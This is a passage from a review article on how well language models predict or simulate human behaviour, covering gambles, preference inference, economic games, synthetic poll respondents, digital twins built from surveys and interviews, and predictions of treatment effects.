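| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
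| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. Step-by-step reasoning brought GPT-4 Turbo's answers much closer to expected value but hardly any closer to people's choices.

GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions went against expected value in about 3 per cent of problems. People went against it in about 26 per cent, apparently counting the more popular gamble in each problem as the human choice. A forecaster who always named the more popular gamble would therefore have matched the human figure, so GPT-4o's lower figure isn't just a side effect of giving the most likely answer, which accounts for much of the excess tidiness in simulated questionnaires.

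Asking for percentages helped a little by lowering GPT-4o's correlation with expected value from 0.94 to 0.85, but it did not improve the model's correlation with people (0.61 against 0.58).

The prompts, however, encouraged the models to calculate expected value by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A good forecaster would know that people with this goal still make mistakes, but the phrase makes expected value an obvious answer. When the models made the choices themselves, to simulate human participants, the prompt never told them to answer as a person. Their high correlations with expected value in that task (0.93 for GPT-4o) are therefore weak evidence of how they expect people to choose.

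In some problems, the rational choice was the option with the lower expected value. According to the prompts, participants received a bonus of 10 per cent of their winnings, and a loss cost them nothing. Suppose that one machine loses $5 for certain, and the other has an even chance of winning $10 or losing $30. The expected values are −$5 and −$10, but the expected bonuses are zero and 50 cents, so someone who wanted the money should choose the second machine. People may therefore have had good reason to depart from expected value in some cases. GPT-4o's answers matched expected value so consistently that it can't often have taken the bonus rule into account. It seems to have calculated expected value from the listed payoffs alone.

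### Inferring what someone likes

The second half of the study looks at the reverse inference, from a choice to the preferences behind it. Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment that Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between bags of candy, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked candy X. Choosing a bag with only X over a bag with four other candies is strong evidence, but taking X when there is only one bag is no evidence. A second version replaced the candies with electric shocks, so that people were choosing what to avoid.

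Psychologists usually model such inferences in two steps. They first assume that people tend to choose what they value most, with some random variation. If U₁, U₂ and so on are the total values of the items in each option, then

probability of choosing option 1 = e^U₁ / (e^U₁ + e^U₂ + …).

They then use Bayes' rule to infer the values from the choice. Suppose that candies A and B are worth 1 each, and that X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. The probability that the person would choose X over A and B together is 0.27 if X is worth 1, and 0.50 if it is worth 2. Seeing that choice raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 0.50 to 0.65. With only one bag, the person would have taken X in either case, so the probability stays at 0.50.

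GPT-4 Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so the models compared them two at a time, and the researchers built a ranking from these comparisons. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. The rational ranking comes from whichever of two versions of the Bayesian model fitted better.

| Rankings compared | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
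| GPT-4o and the rational ranking | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| People and the rational ranking | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with people was only 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks. The weaker models mostly matched people less closely, but they also improved with reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share the human expectation that other people act rationally, although people often don't. The results for the shocks support this. People departed somewhat from the rational ranking, and GPT-4o was closer to the people than to the ranking. We would expect the reverse if it had only been solving a probability problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that models and people may share some mental shortcuts. The researchers also changed the format of the experiment and shuffled the items, which makes it unlikely that the models were repeating published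 results.

### Whether the model learned this from people's beliefs

The two halves of the study test different kinds of rationality, since someone can reliably pick their favourite candy and still be bad at weighing a 3 per cent chance of losing $40. The candy task requires only assuming that people tend to take what they like. This folk theory is broadly true, so a model that had learned how people behave would give much the same ranking. Liu and colleagues also had no data on what the choosers really liked.

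Human behaviour does differ from expected value in gambles, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask anyone to predict other people's choices between the gambles. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people's predictions of others' choices were closer to expected value than the predictors' own choices were. When people sought or avoided risk, they expected others to do the same, but less strongly.

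This matches the direction of the models' error but probably not its size. Someone who expects a weaker version of the human pattern will still often expect the majority to choose against expected value. If Faro and Rottenstreich's result holds for the gambles in choices13k, a model that had learned the folk theory should have predicted such majorities in far more than 3 per cent of problems. GPT-4o's predictions look more like those of the textbook theory, or like the results of a calculation.

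People also don't always assume that others are rational. In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone were rational and knew that everyone else was, they would all pick zero. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In practice, people's first guesses average about 37, as if they expected the others to average about 55, close to what random choices would give. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people chose numbers closer to the equilibrium when playing against language models than against other people.

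### Solving the problem in place of the person

Language models' tendency to answer too well was reported before these studies of gambles. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Aher, Arriaga and Kalai published in 2023 on the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people's imperfect estimates average out to a good one. Simulated participants played by GPT-4 often gave the exact answer, so there were no errors to average out. Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy distortion. No folk theory says that ordinary people know the exact answer to such questions, so GPT-4's own knowledge presumably carried over into the simulated participants' answers.

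A check that Liu and colleagues ran provides similar evidence. They had GPT-4o predict which gambles people of different ages and genders would choose, and which a monkey would choose. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with expected value at about 0.97 for people and 0.87 for the monkey. Few people believe that monkeys multiply payoffs by probabilities, so most of the 0.87 must come from GPT-4o's own calculation, which could also explain most of the 0.97.

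Describing the chooser as a monkey made GPT-4o's predictions less rational. These predictions were also closer to real human choices, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with about 0.54 for the predictions about people. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational choices when the prompt called for them, but it did not do this enough when predicting people's choices.

GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers also fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared them with 18 theories of choice, and the best fit was a mixture in which people mostly treat probabilities correctly but sometimes ignore them. People don't choose that way, and it would be an odd theory of how they do, but a model that had to answer without working anything out might well produce such results.

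### What newer models choose for themselves

The 2026 studies of gambles and purchases test what models choose, not what they predict people will choose. They are still useful because they show when a model is likely to have a calculated answer available.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles in various forms. The human choices barely correlated with expected value (0.14), probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from it. For frontier models that reason at length, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with expected value was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, it was below 0.5. No frontier model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with the human choices.

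Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning moves models closer to expected value. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 behaved like the conversational models, while a version trained for mathematics was much closer to expected value. Training in mathematics is unlikely to teach a model much about people, but it would make the model better at calculating expected value. When Ge and colleagues made that calculation harder by replacing the stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, all the frontier models moved away from expected value and towards the human choices.

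Newer models follow expected value closely but not perfectly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered nine models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble in 94 to 99.9 per cent of trials where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10 per cent of trials where it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount, as people generally do with gains.

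Bini and colleagues put classic questions from psychology to models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models were more rational on questions about judging evidence and probability, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. But on questions about preferences, such as Kahneman and Tversky's, which have no calculable answer, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave the typical human answer to four of the six. A general belief that people are rational would not produce this split, though the models may have remembered the human answers to famous questions.

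Memorization is a less likely explanation for the results in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), because the questions were new. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. All of them chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it presented it as routine, on average more than twice as often. Earlier research found similar shifts in people.

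However, current models can apparently be swayed in the same direction as people without weighing things up as people do. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people care more about quality and less about price when they buy a treat. In the ten models where they could measure this, they found both changes in only 26 per cent of combinations of model and type of prompt.

### Games against other players

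In a game, the best choice depends on what the other players will do, so a model's choices may reveal what it expects of them. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the beauty contest, a number-guessing game. HSE University lists ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), the models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. When the target is two-thirds of the average guess, 18 makes sense if the others average 27, which overestimates how far ahead people think.

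With only two players, the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose, but Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models failed to identify this. The models may have learned from text that clever players guess low, without working out when zero is safe.

In a less famous game, older models reasoned less deeply than people. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2025) had eight models play a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17, but seven of the eight models mostly asked for 19 or 20. Some misunderstood the rules, and Claude 3 Opus gave fairness as the reason for its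 high requests. The models could recite the instructions of the beauty contest in at least 75 per cent of attempts, but almost never those of this game. They may have appeared to reason more deeply in the beauty contest partly because their training data described it.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that models can differ sharply even when given identical instructions. They used 121 games in which two players each decide whether to cooperate, with payoffs that range from clearly favoring cooperation to penalizing it. More than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had already played them. The table shows how each model's cooperation rates across the games correlated with the human rates and with the Nash equilibrium.

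| | People | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | – |

Llama matched people's behavior more closely than equilibrium theory did, while Qwen matched the theory. Both models learned from large amounts of internet text, so learning from such text doesn't always make a model too rational.

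Llama reproduced the human pattern only after the researchers had it reason through set steps and used Qwen to discard illogical answers. When it had to answer with a single letter, its choices were almost random. The researchers had also revised the instructions repeatedly to correct misunderstandings. Since the prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, Llama was not imitating anyone in particular. It may have compared payoffs by simple rules similar to the ones people use. For instance, it cooperated mostly when cooperating alone paid at least as much as defecting alone, a rule that also describes the largest group of human players.

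Newer models differ even more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In ten-round games, a purely selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time. These differences were more closely associated with the developer than with model size, so they probably reflect how each company trains its assistant rather than a theory of human nature that the models share.

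### Separating the two

Telling a model what the other players did can separate its picture of people from its own problem-solving, because a strange response then can't be due to a mistaken guess about the others. Teo told models the others' average contribution in a public goods game, in which four players decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. In the ordinary repeated version, people's contributions fell over the rounds, while those of Qwen 2.5 models of every size stayed level or rose, so the models were less selfishly rational than people in this version.

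In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) recorded the activations of four open models as they played 144 simple games. The researchers could read from the last layer which action the payoffs favoured for the model, but not which they favoured for the opponent. Their simple method could miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, the result suggests that a model can make a sensible strategic choice while representing little of the other player's interests, which is a reason not to treat such a choice as a prediction about people.

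In prediction tasks, researchers can vary the description of the chooser while keeping the problem the same, as Liu and colleagues did with the monkey. The prompt should leave out any statement that the person wants to maximize money. If a model gives nearly the same answers for a typical person, an economist and a five-year-old, it is reporting its own solution rather than predicting the person's choice. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think as a rational investor made their answers only slightly more rational, so a single instruction may be too weak to reveal the difference.

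Having models answer without reasoning is a poor solution, and what they reason about may matter more than whether they reason. Without reasoning, Liu and colleagues' models were less rational but also mostly worse at predicting people. In *MIMESIS* (2026), models trained to simulate people scored 1.5 to 1.8 points higher on the study's simulation index when they reasoned before answering.

Better instructions and human examples can also change how models reason. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, built simulated players from instructions based on behavioural theory and chose among them using human data from a few "seed" games. The players then predicted how people would begin 1,500 new games, sampled from more than 880,000. On average, their predictions were better than those of equilibrium theory, a standard model of limited reasoning, and AI agents without this preparation.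 No one had played the new games before, so the models can't have memorized the results and must have contained some usable knowledge of how people play that ordinary prompts had failed to bring out.

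## Simulated poll respondents and digital twins

Opinion polls avoid one difficulty of the studies of gambles and games, because a model can't calculate whether a voter approves of the president.

Argyle and colleagues started much of this research in 2023, when they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 demographic profiles and had it answer survey questions as the people described. According to *Plausible but Not Valid*, they reported that these simulated respondents, called silicon samples, mirror how attitudes are distributed among people with a given profile, and that GPT-3 could reproduce the direction of several differences in American political attitudes.

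### Simulated polls against real ones

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

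Earlier tests by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found similar problems. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the company's results on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. The models missed the real percentages by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents it reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump. Errors were even larger for some smaller groups, though polls of real people are also imprecise for small groups. About 3 per cent of people answered "don't know", but the best model almost never did.

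Later systems did better on the most familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four further experiments for Verasight. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on the congressional vote. It was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters often publish results on presidential approval, so a model could get close by remembering them. Opinions on a new question may also be less settled and harder for anyone to predict.

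Adding simulated respondents barely reduced the error, which was 6.8 points with 500 of them and 6.7 with 5,000. In a random sample of people, the typical sampling error for an evenly split question is 50/√n percentage points, or about 2.2 points for 500 people and 0.7 for 5,000. But when a model has a mistaken picture of the population, generating more respondents from it does not correct the mistake.

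An election is a useful test because the result can't be in the training text. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that across 14 races, synthetic survey data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls on the same day. The real polls were slightly more accurate, but 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely.

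### The right direction and the wrong size

A forecast based on a stereotype can correctly identify which group is more likely to hold an opinion and still be less accurate than one that ignores group differences. Suppose a country has equal numbers of rural and urban residents, and 60 per cent of rural residents and 50 per cent of urban residents support a policy. The table compares four invented forecasts, all of which correctly put national support at 55 per cent.

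| Forecast | Rural | Urban | Gap | Error for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 75% | 35% | 40 | 15 |
| Compressed | 57% | 53% | 4 | 3 |
| National average for both | 55% | 55% | 0 | 5 |
| Reversed | 50% | 60% | −10 | 10 |

If the real gap is g and the forecast gap is m, the error for each group is half the difference between m and g. Using the national average for everyone gives an error of g/2. A forecast with the correct direction is therefore more accurate than the national average only if its gap is less than twice the real one. A researcher who checked only the direction or the national figure would miss the exaggeration.

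A model could exaggerate the gap between two groups without having learned an exaggerated stereotype. Suppose it has learned that 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another agree with a statement, but it gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group. Everyone in the first group then agrees and everyone in the second disagrees, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 80 and 60 per cent, everyone in both groups agrees, and a gap of 20 points disappears. Real models don't go this far, but even a partial tendency would produce the nearly universal answers that Smith and colleagues found, and would exaggerate some group differences while shrinking others.

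Asking a model directly for the percentages would distinguish this mechanism from a mistaken stereotype. In Jang and colleagues' study, direct descriptions were more accurate than role-play, so at least part of the error in simulated polls probably comes from the role-play. But a good match with published percentages doesn't show that the role-play works. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's argument that a model could achieve the same match by estimating the population directly.

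Some of the evidence for exaggerated group differences has another weakness. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated answers with those in the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Its stereotyping index measures how much more of the variation in answers group membership explains in the simulation than among real people. The index was positive for essentially every model and style of prompt. When people were grouped by country, nearly all 32 combinations of question and country were significantly too high for two Claude models and the larger Llama model. Cramér's V, a second measure of association, runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't require assigning numbers to the answers. The reported median differences in V between simulated and real people ranged from 0.11 to 0.17.

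The benchmark calls the simulated population a caricature, but groups can account for too much of the variation even when the gaps between them are correct. Suppose two equally large groups average 4.5 and 5.5 on a ten-point scale. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the group accounts for about 6 per cent of the total variance:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4) ≈ 0.06.

If a model gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation within groups to 0.5, the share rises to 50 per cent because members of each group are too similar to each other. Smith and colleagues' finding is about the differences between groups themselves, so it is better evidence that those differences are too large.

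*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* describes research from 2024 in which the associations between people's characteristics and their simulated answers often differed from those in the survey, and sometimes had the opposite sign. A reversed sign is harder to explain by a forecaster's caution, because removing noise would preserve the sign, and good predictions from a few facts generally would too.

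*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports predictions that researchers registered before collecting the answers. One question asked how long people kept their windows open. The simulated respondents showed almost no difference between city and county residents (0.07 standard deviations), but actual city residents kept their windows open longer than county residents (0.41). In the simulation, Black respondents kept their windows open for a shorter time than white respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, while the real difference was small and in the other direction (0.11).

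The simulation made some errors, but it predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four ways the researchers divided the respondents. It also ranked 22 candidate questions by their average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. No one had answered the questions when the simulation was run, so the results can't have been in the model's training data.

### Twins of real Americans

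A model could get a group's average right without any information about its individual members. Digital twins allow a stricter test because each simulated answer can be compared with the same person's real answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 164 outcomes across 19 preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

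The 1,784 participants had earlier spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. For each twin, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all of one person's earlier answers and had it take the new studies in that person's place. They also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education, religion and political party, and with no information at all.

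They measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between the simulated and real answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers for each outcome.

| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
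|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were not more accurate than the demographic prompts by a statistically significant margin, and they were only slightly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. But this accuracy measure favors answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, always answering 4 scores 0.71. The correlation better shows whether a model can tell people apart, and it was higher when the model had the person's earlier answers.

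Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic prompt might produce 3 for both. The full twins might produce 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. On the real version of this question, adding the earlier answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

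The twins did use the individual information, but the average accuracies in the table are almost identical because it improved their predictions too little to affect accuracy much. For well-calibrated predictions, the typical error is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation with people's answers. Raising r from 0.145 to 0.197 therefore reduces the error by less than 1 per cent, about as much as the accuracy figures imply.

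Random error in people's answers can't explain the low correlation. Even if the average outcome had a reliability of only 0.50, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.197 to 0.28. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

Averages over all the twins also differed from the human averages, by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of a random sample of about ten people would have a similar error.

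### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins distort people's answers. They identify the first two, insufficient individuation and stereotyping, mainly by measuring how far the full twins' answers were from other sets of answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Full twins compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Twins built from demographic facts | 0.132 |
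| The model with no information | 0.175 |
| The real people | 0.252 |

The full twins were closer to the uninformed model than to the people they represented, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the twins were not individualized enough. The full twins were closest to the demographic twins, which they interpret as stereotyping. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

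A forecaster with no stereotypes could give both results. Suppose a regression predicts people's answers from demographic facts with a correlation of 0.3, and from those facts plus many others with a correlation of 0.5. If the variance of people's answers is 1, the average squared distances are

between the two predictions: 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.16

between the fuller prediction and the person: 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

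The regression gives demographics exactly the weight the data warrant, yet its full predictions are much closer to its demographic predictions than to people's actual answers. With the same demographic facts, its full predictions would be closer to the actual answers only if their correlation with those answers exceeded about 0.74. The low spread of the twins' answers is also unsurprising, because calibrated guesses that correlate at 0.2 with people's answers should vary only a fifth as much as those answers. These comparisons show that the twins are poor substitutes for individuals, but not that GPT-4.1 has learned exaggerated generalizations about demographic groups.

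Representation bias means that the twins were more accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from 61 demographic indicators. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Cautious prediction may explain some of this, since people with moderate views probably give more middling answers, and cautious predictions are closer to those answers. People also differ in how consistently they answer, so a model that represented everyone equally well could still be less accurate for some groups.

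The evidence for ideological bias comes from comparing average answers in several of the studies. The twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. However, they marked creative ideas down for coming from humans. Peng and colleagues suggest that these attitudes could come from the training text, reinforcement learning with human feedback or the model's standing instructions. One would expect training an assistant to produce a trusting, cooperative tone, but the study didn't include a base model for comparison.

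The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people sometimes made mistakes, and they chose answers that reflect good quantitative intuition more often than people did. They also failed to reproduce two known irregularities in people's product choices. In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse version of one product makes the better version more popular. In the compromise effect, a product gains buyers when it becomes the middle option.

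The twins could respond very much like people when GPT-4.1 could recall a famous experiment. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to accept whichever option is already selected, in a classic test but not in a new one. If the model had learned a general regularity about defaults and applied it when imitating people, it should have shown the effect in both tests. Its response to the classic test probably came from text about that experiment.

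### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since rewritten with results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood and family to views on current social issues. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

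The researchers gave Claude different information about each person and asked it to reproduce that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. They withheld the target answers and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interviews or with other survey questions.

Prompts containing a participant's demographics produced that person's exact answer 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for always picking the most common answer in the sample. Prompts containing the participant's short self-description were right 59.7 per cent of the time. Using interviews raised the figure to 69.4 per cent, and using interviews with survey answers raised it to 72.8 per cent.

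Very little of this accuracy depended on how people talked. It fell only to 68.7 per cent when Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, and to 67.1 per cent when they instead randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

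Gradient-boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6 per cent using demographics and other survey answers. Unlike Claude, this method was trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting. Claude must therefore have already known a lot about how people's circumstances and attitudes are related. Some of that knowledge could be folk theory, but a folk theory that was badly wrong about these questions would have been a poor substitute for the data.

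Richer information also made the simulated population less tidy. The table compares three of the measures and how widely answers vary for the General Social Survey questions.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between questions, ignoring sign | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
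| Share of variance on the largest dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average correlation with political ideology, ignoring sign | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Noise removal explains only a small part of the excess correlation. On questions with ordered answers, people's answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. If every question were that reliable, correcting for noise would raise the average human correlation from 0.12 to about 0.16 (0.12 / 0.76). The simulations' average was still higher than that, even with the richest information.

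Predicting from few facts explains more of the correlations. If it is a major cause, they should fall as the model learns more about each person, and they did. The demographic prompts included political ideology, so a model with no other information would probably base its answers on it. The regression formula from the previous sections, r/R, divides the real correlation by the correlation between predictions and people's answers. With a real correlation of 0.26 with ideology and an R of about 0.46, it gives 0.57.

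Park and colleagues' work with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, supports the same conclusion. They trained it further on other participants' answers to the target questions. Compared with Claude prompted with demographics, this reduced distortion on eight measures by a median of 28 per cent when the model had only demographic information about each person, and by 69 per cent when it had interviews and surveys. If the main problem had been a mistaken theory, training on real answers should have corrected much of it even without the interviews. Some distortion remained even when the trained model had the interviews and surveys, so limited information may not be the whole explanation. Bang and colleagues also mention work by Moon and colleagues in which further training did not reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey.

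Interviews and surveys did not correct hyper-rationality, however. When Claude was given them, its choices in five economic games had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic prompts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Further training of Qwen replaced hyper-rationality with excessive generosity, without reducing the overall distortion. Hyper-rationality is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of information about the individuals. The results are more consistent with Claude working out a sensible move itself, as models seemed to do with gambles.

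The interviews also reversed the comparisons that Peng and colleagues use as signs of poor individuation and stereotyping. When Claude simulated people from their demographics, its answers matched those of a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and those of the actual person 61 per cent of the time. When it used interviews and surveys, its answers matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time. These simulations also matched the person 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a prediction from demographics.

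Accuracy also varied less between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, and the consistency of the groups' own answers over two weeks differed by the same amount. On questions related to ideology, answers from both the demographic and the richer prompts had at most a tiny partisan lean. This is compatible with the ideological bias Peng and colleagues found, which mostly concerned trust and technology rather than party politics.

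### How the yardstick changes the verdict

Park and colleagues' results look excellent or modest depending on the comparison. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, which is 79.5 per cent here. The last column of the table instead takes the gap between that rate and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and shows how much of it each method closes.

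| Method | Accuracy | Divided by people's consistency | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Nearly all of the demographic prompts' 76 per cent score comes from knowing which answers are common. The interviews do add information about individuals, by either standard.

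A model could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. If someone gives one of two possible answers 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, they will repeat an earlier answer 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts their usual answer will be right 80 per cent of the time. A model that removed the noise from people's answers could therefore exceed 79.5 per cent, but none of the simulations did.

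Correlations can also measure different things. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question. They note that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study calculated it across questions for each person. A model that gave everyone the average answer to each question could do well on the second measure, because some statements are more popular than others, but it couldn't predict who is more likely to agree with any of them.

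The two studies also gave the models different tasks. Park and colleagues got their best results on established survey questions about politics, religion and family, and interviews about people's lives and views probably help predict those answers. Peng and colleagues tested many new questions, often on subjects that the earlier answers hardly touched. For example, someone's personality scores may be little help in predicting how they would judge a streaming service's recommendations.

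Simulated respondents can also give consistent answers that don't match people's. Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three successive weeks, with real and simulated respondents. *Consistently Wrong*, a summary on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the best method of generating respondents was nearly as consistent from week to week as the human samples, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87. But agreement with the human answers averaged below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated samples.

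How good a simulation has to be depends on its use. Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents may be suitable for testing question wording or comparing broad groups, where a rough ranking may be enough. They argue that a simulation meant to replace individuals must also reproduce the variation among similar people, including contradictory answers, weakly organized attitudes and failures to answer.

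## Predicting the results of psychology experiments

Unlike a survey, which records what people think, an experiment measures whether something changes what they think. For example, researchers might randomly divide people into two groups, show a message to only one group, and compare the groups' average answers. The difference between the averages is the treatment effect. Researchers often express it in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.20 means the averages differ by a fifth of the usual spread of answers.

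Knowing the typical answer to a question helps a model match survey results but helps little in predicting a treatment effect, because the treatment and control groups start from much the same typical answer. Experiments also provide cases where the literature doesn't match how people behave, since some published findings disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment with more participants. A model should reproduce those findings if it follows the original literature, but not if it has learned how people behave.

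A model that simulates realistic answers can still estimate treatment effects poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three older, inexpensive models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as ordinary regressions trained on human data (23 to 24). But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Showing the models answers from similar real people improved their predictions of individual answers, but it made their estimates of treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

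### Seventy American survey experiments

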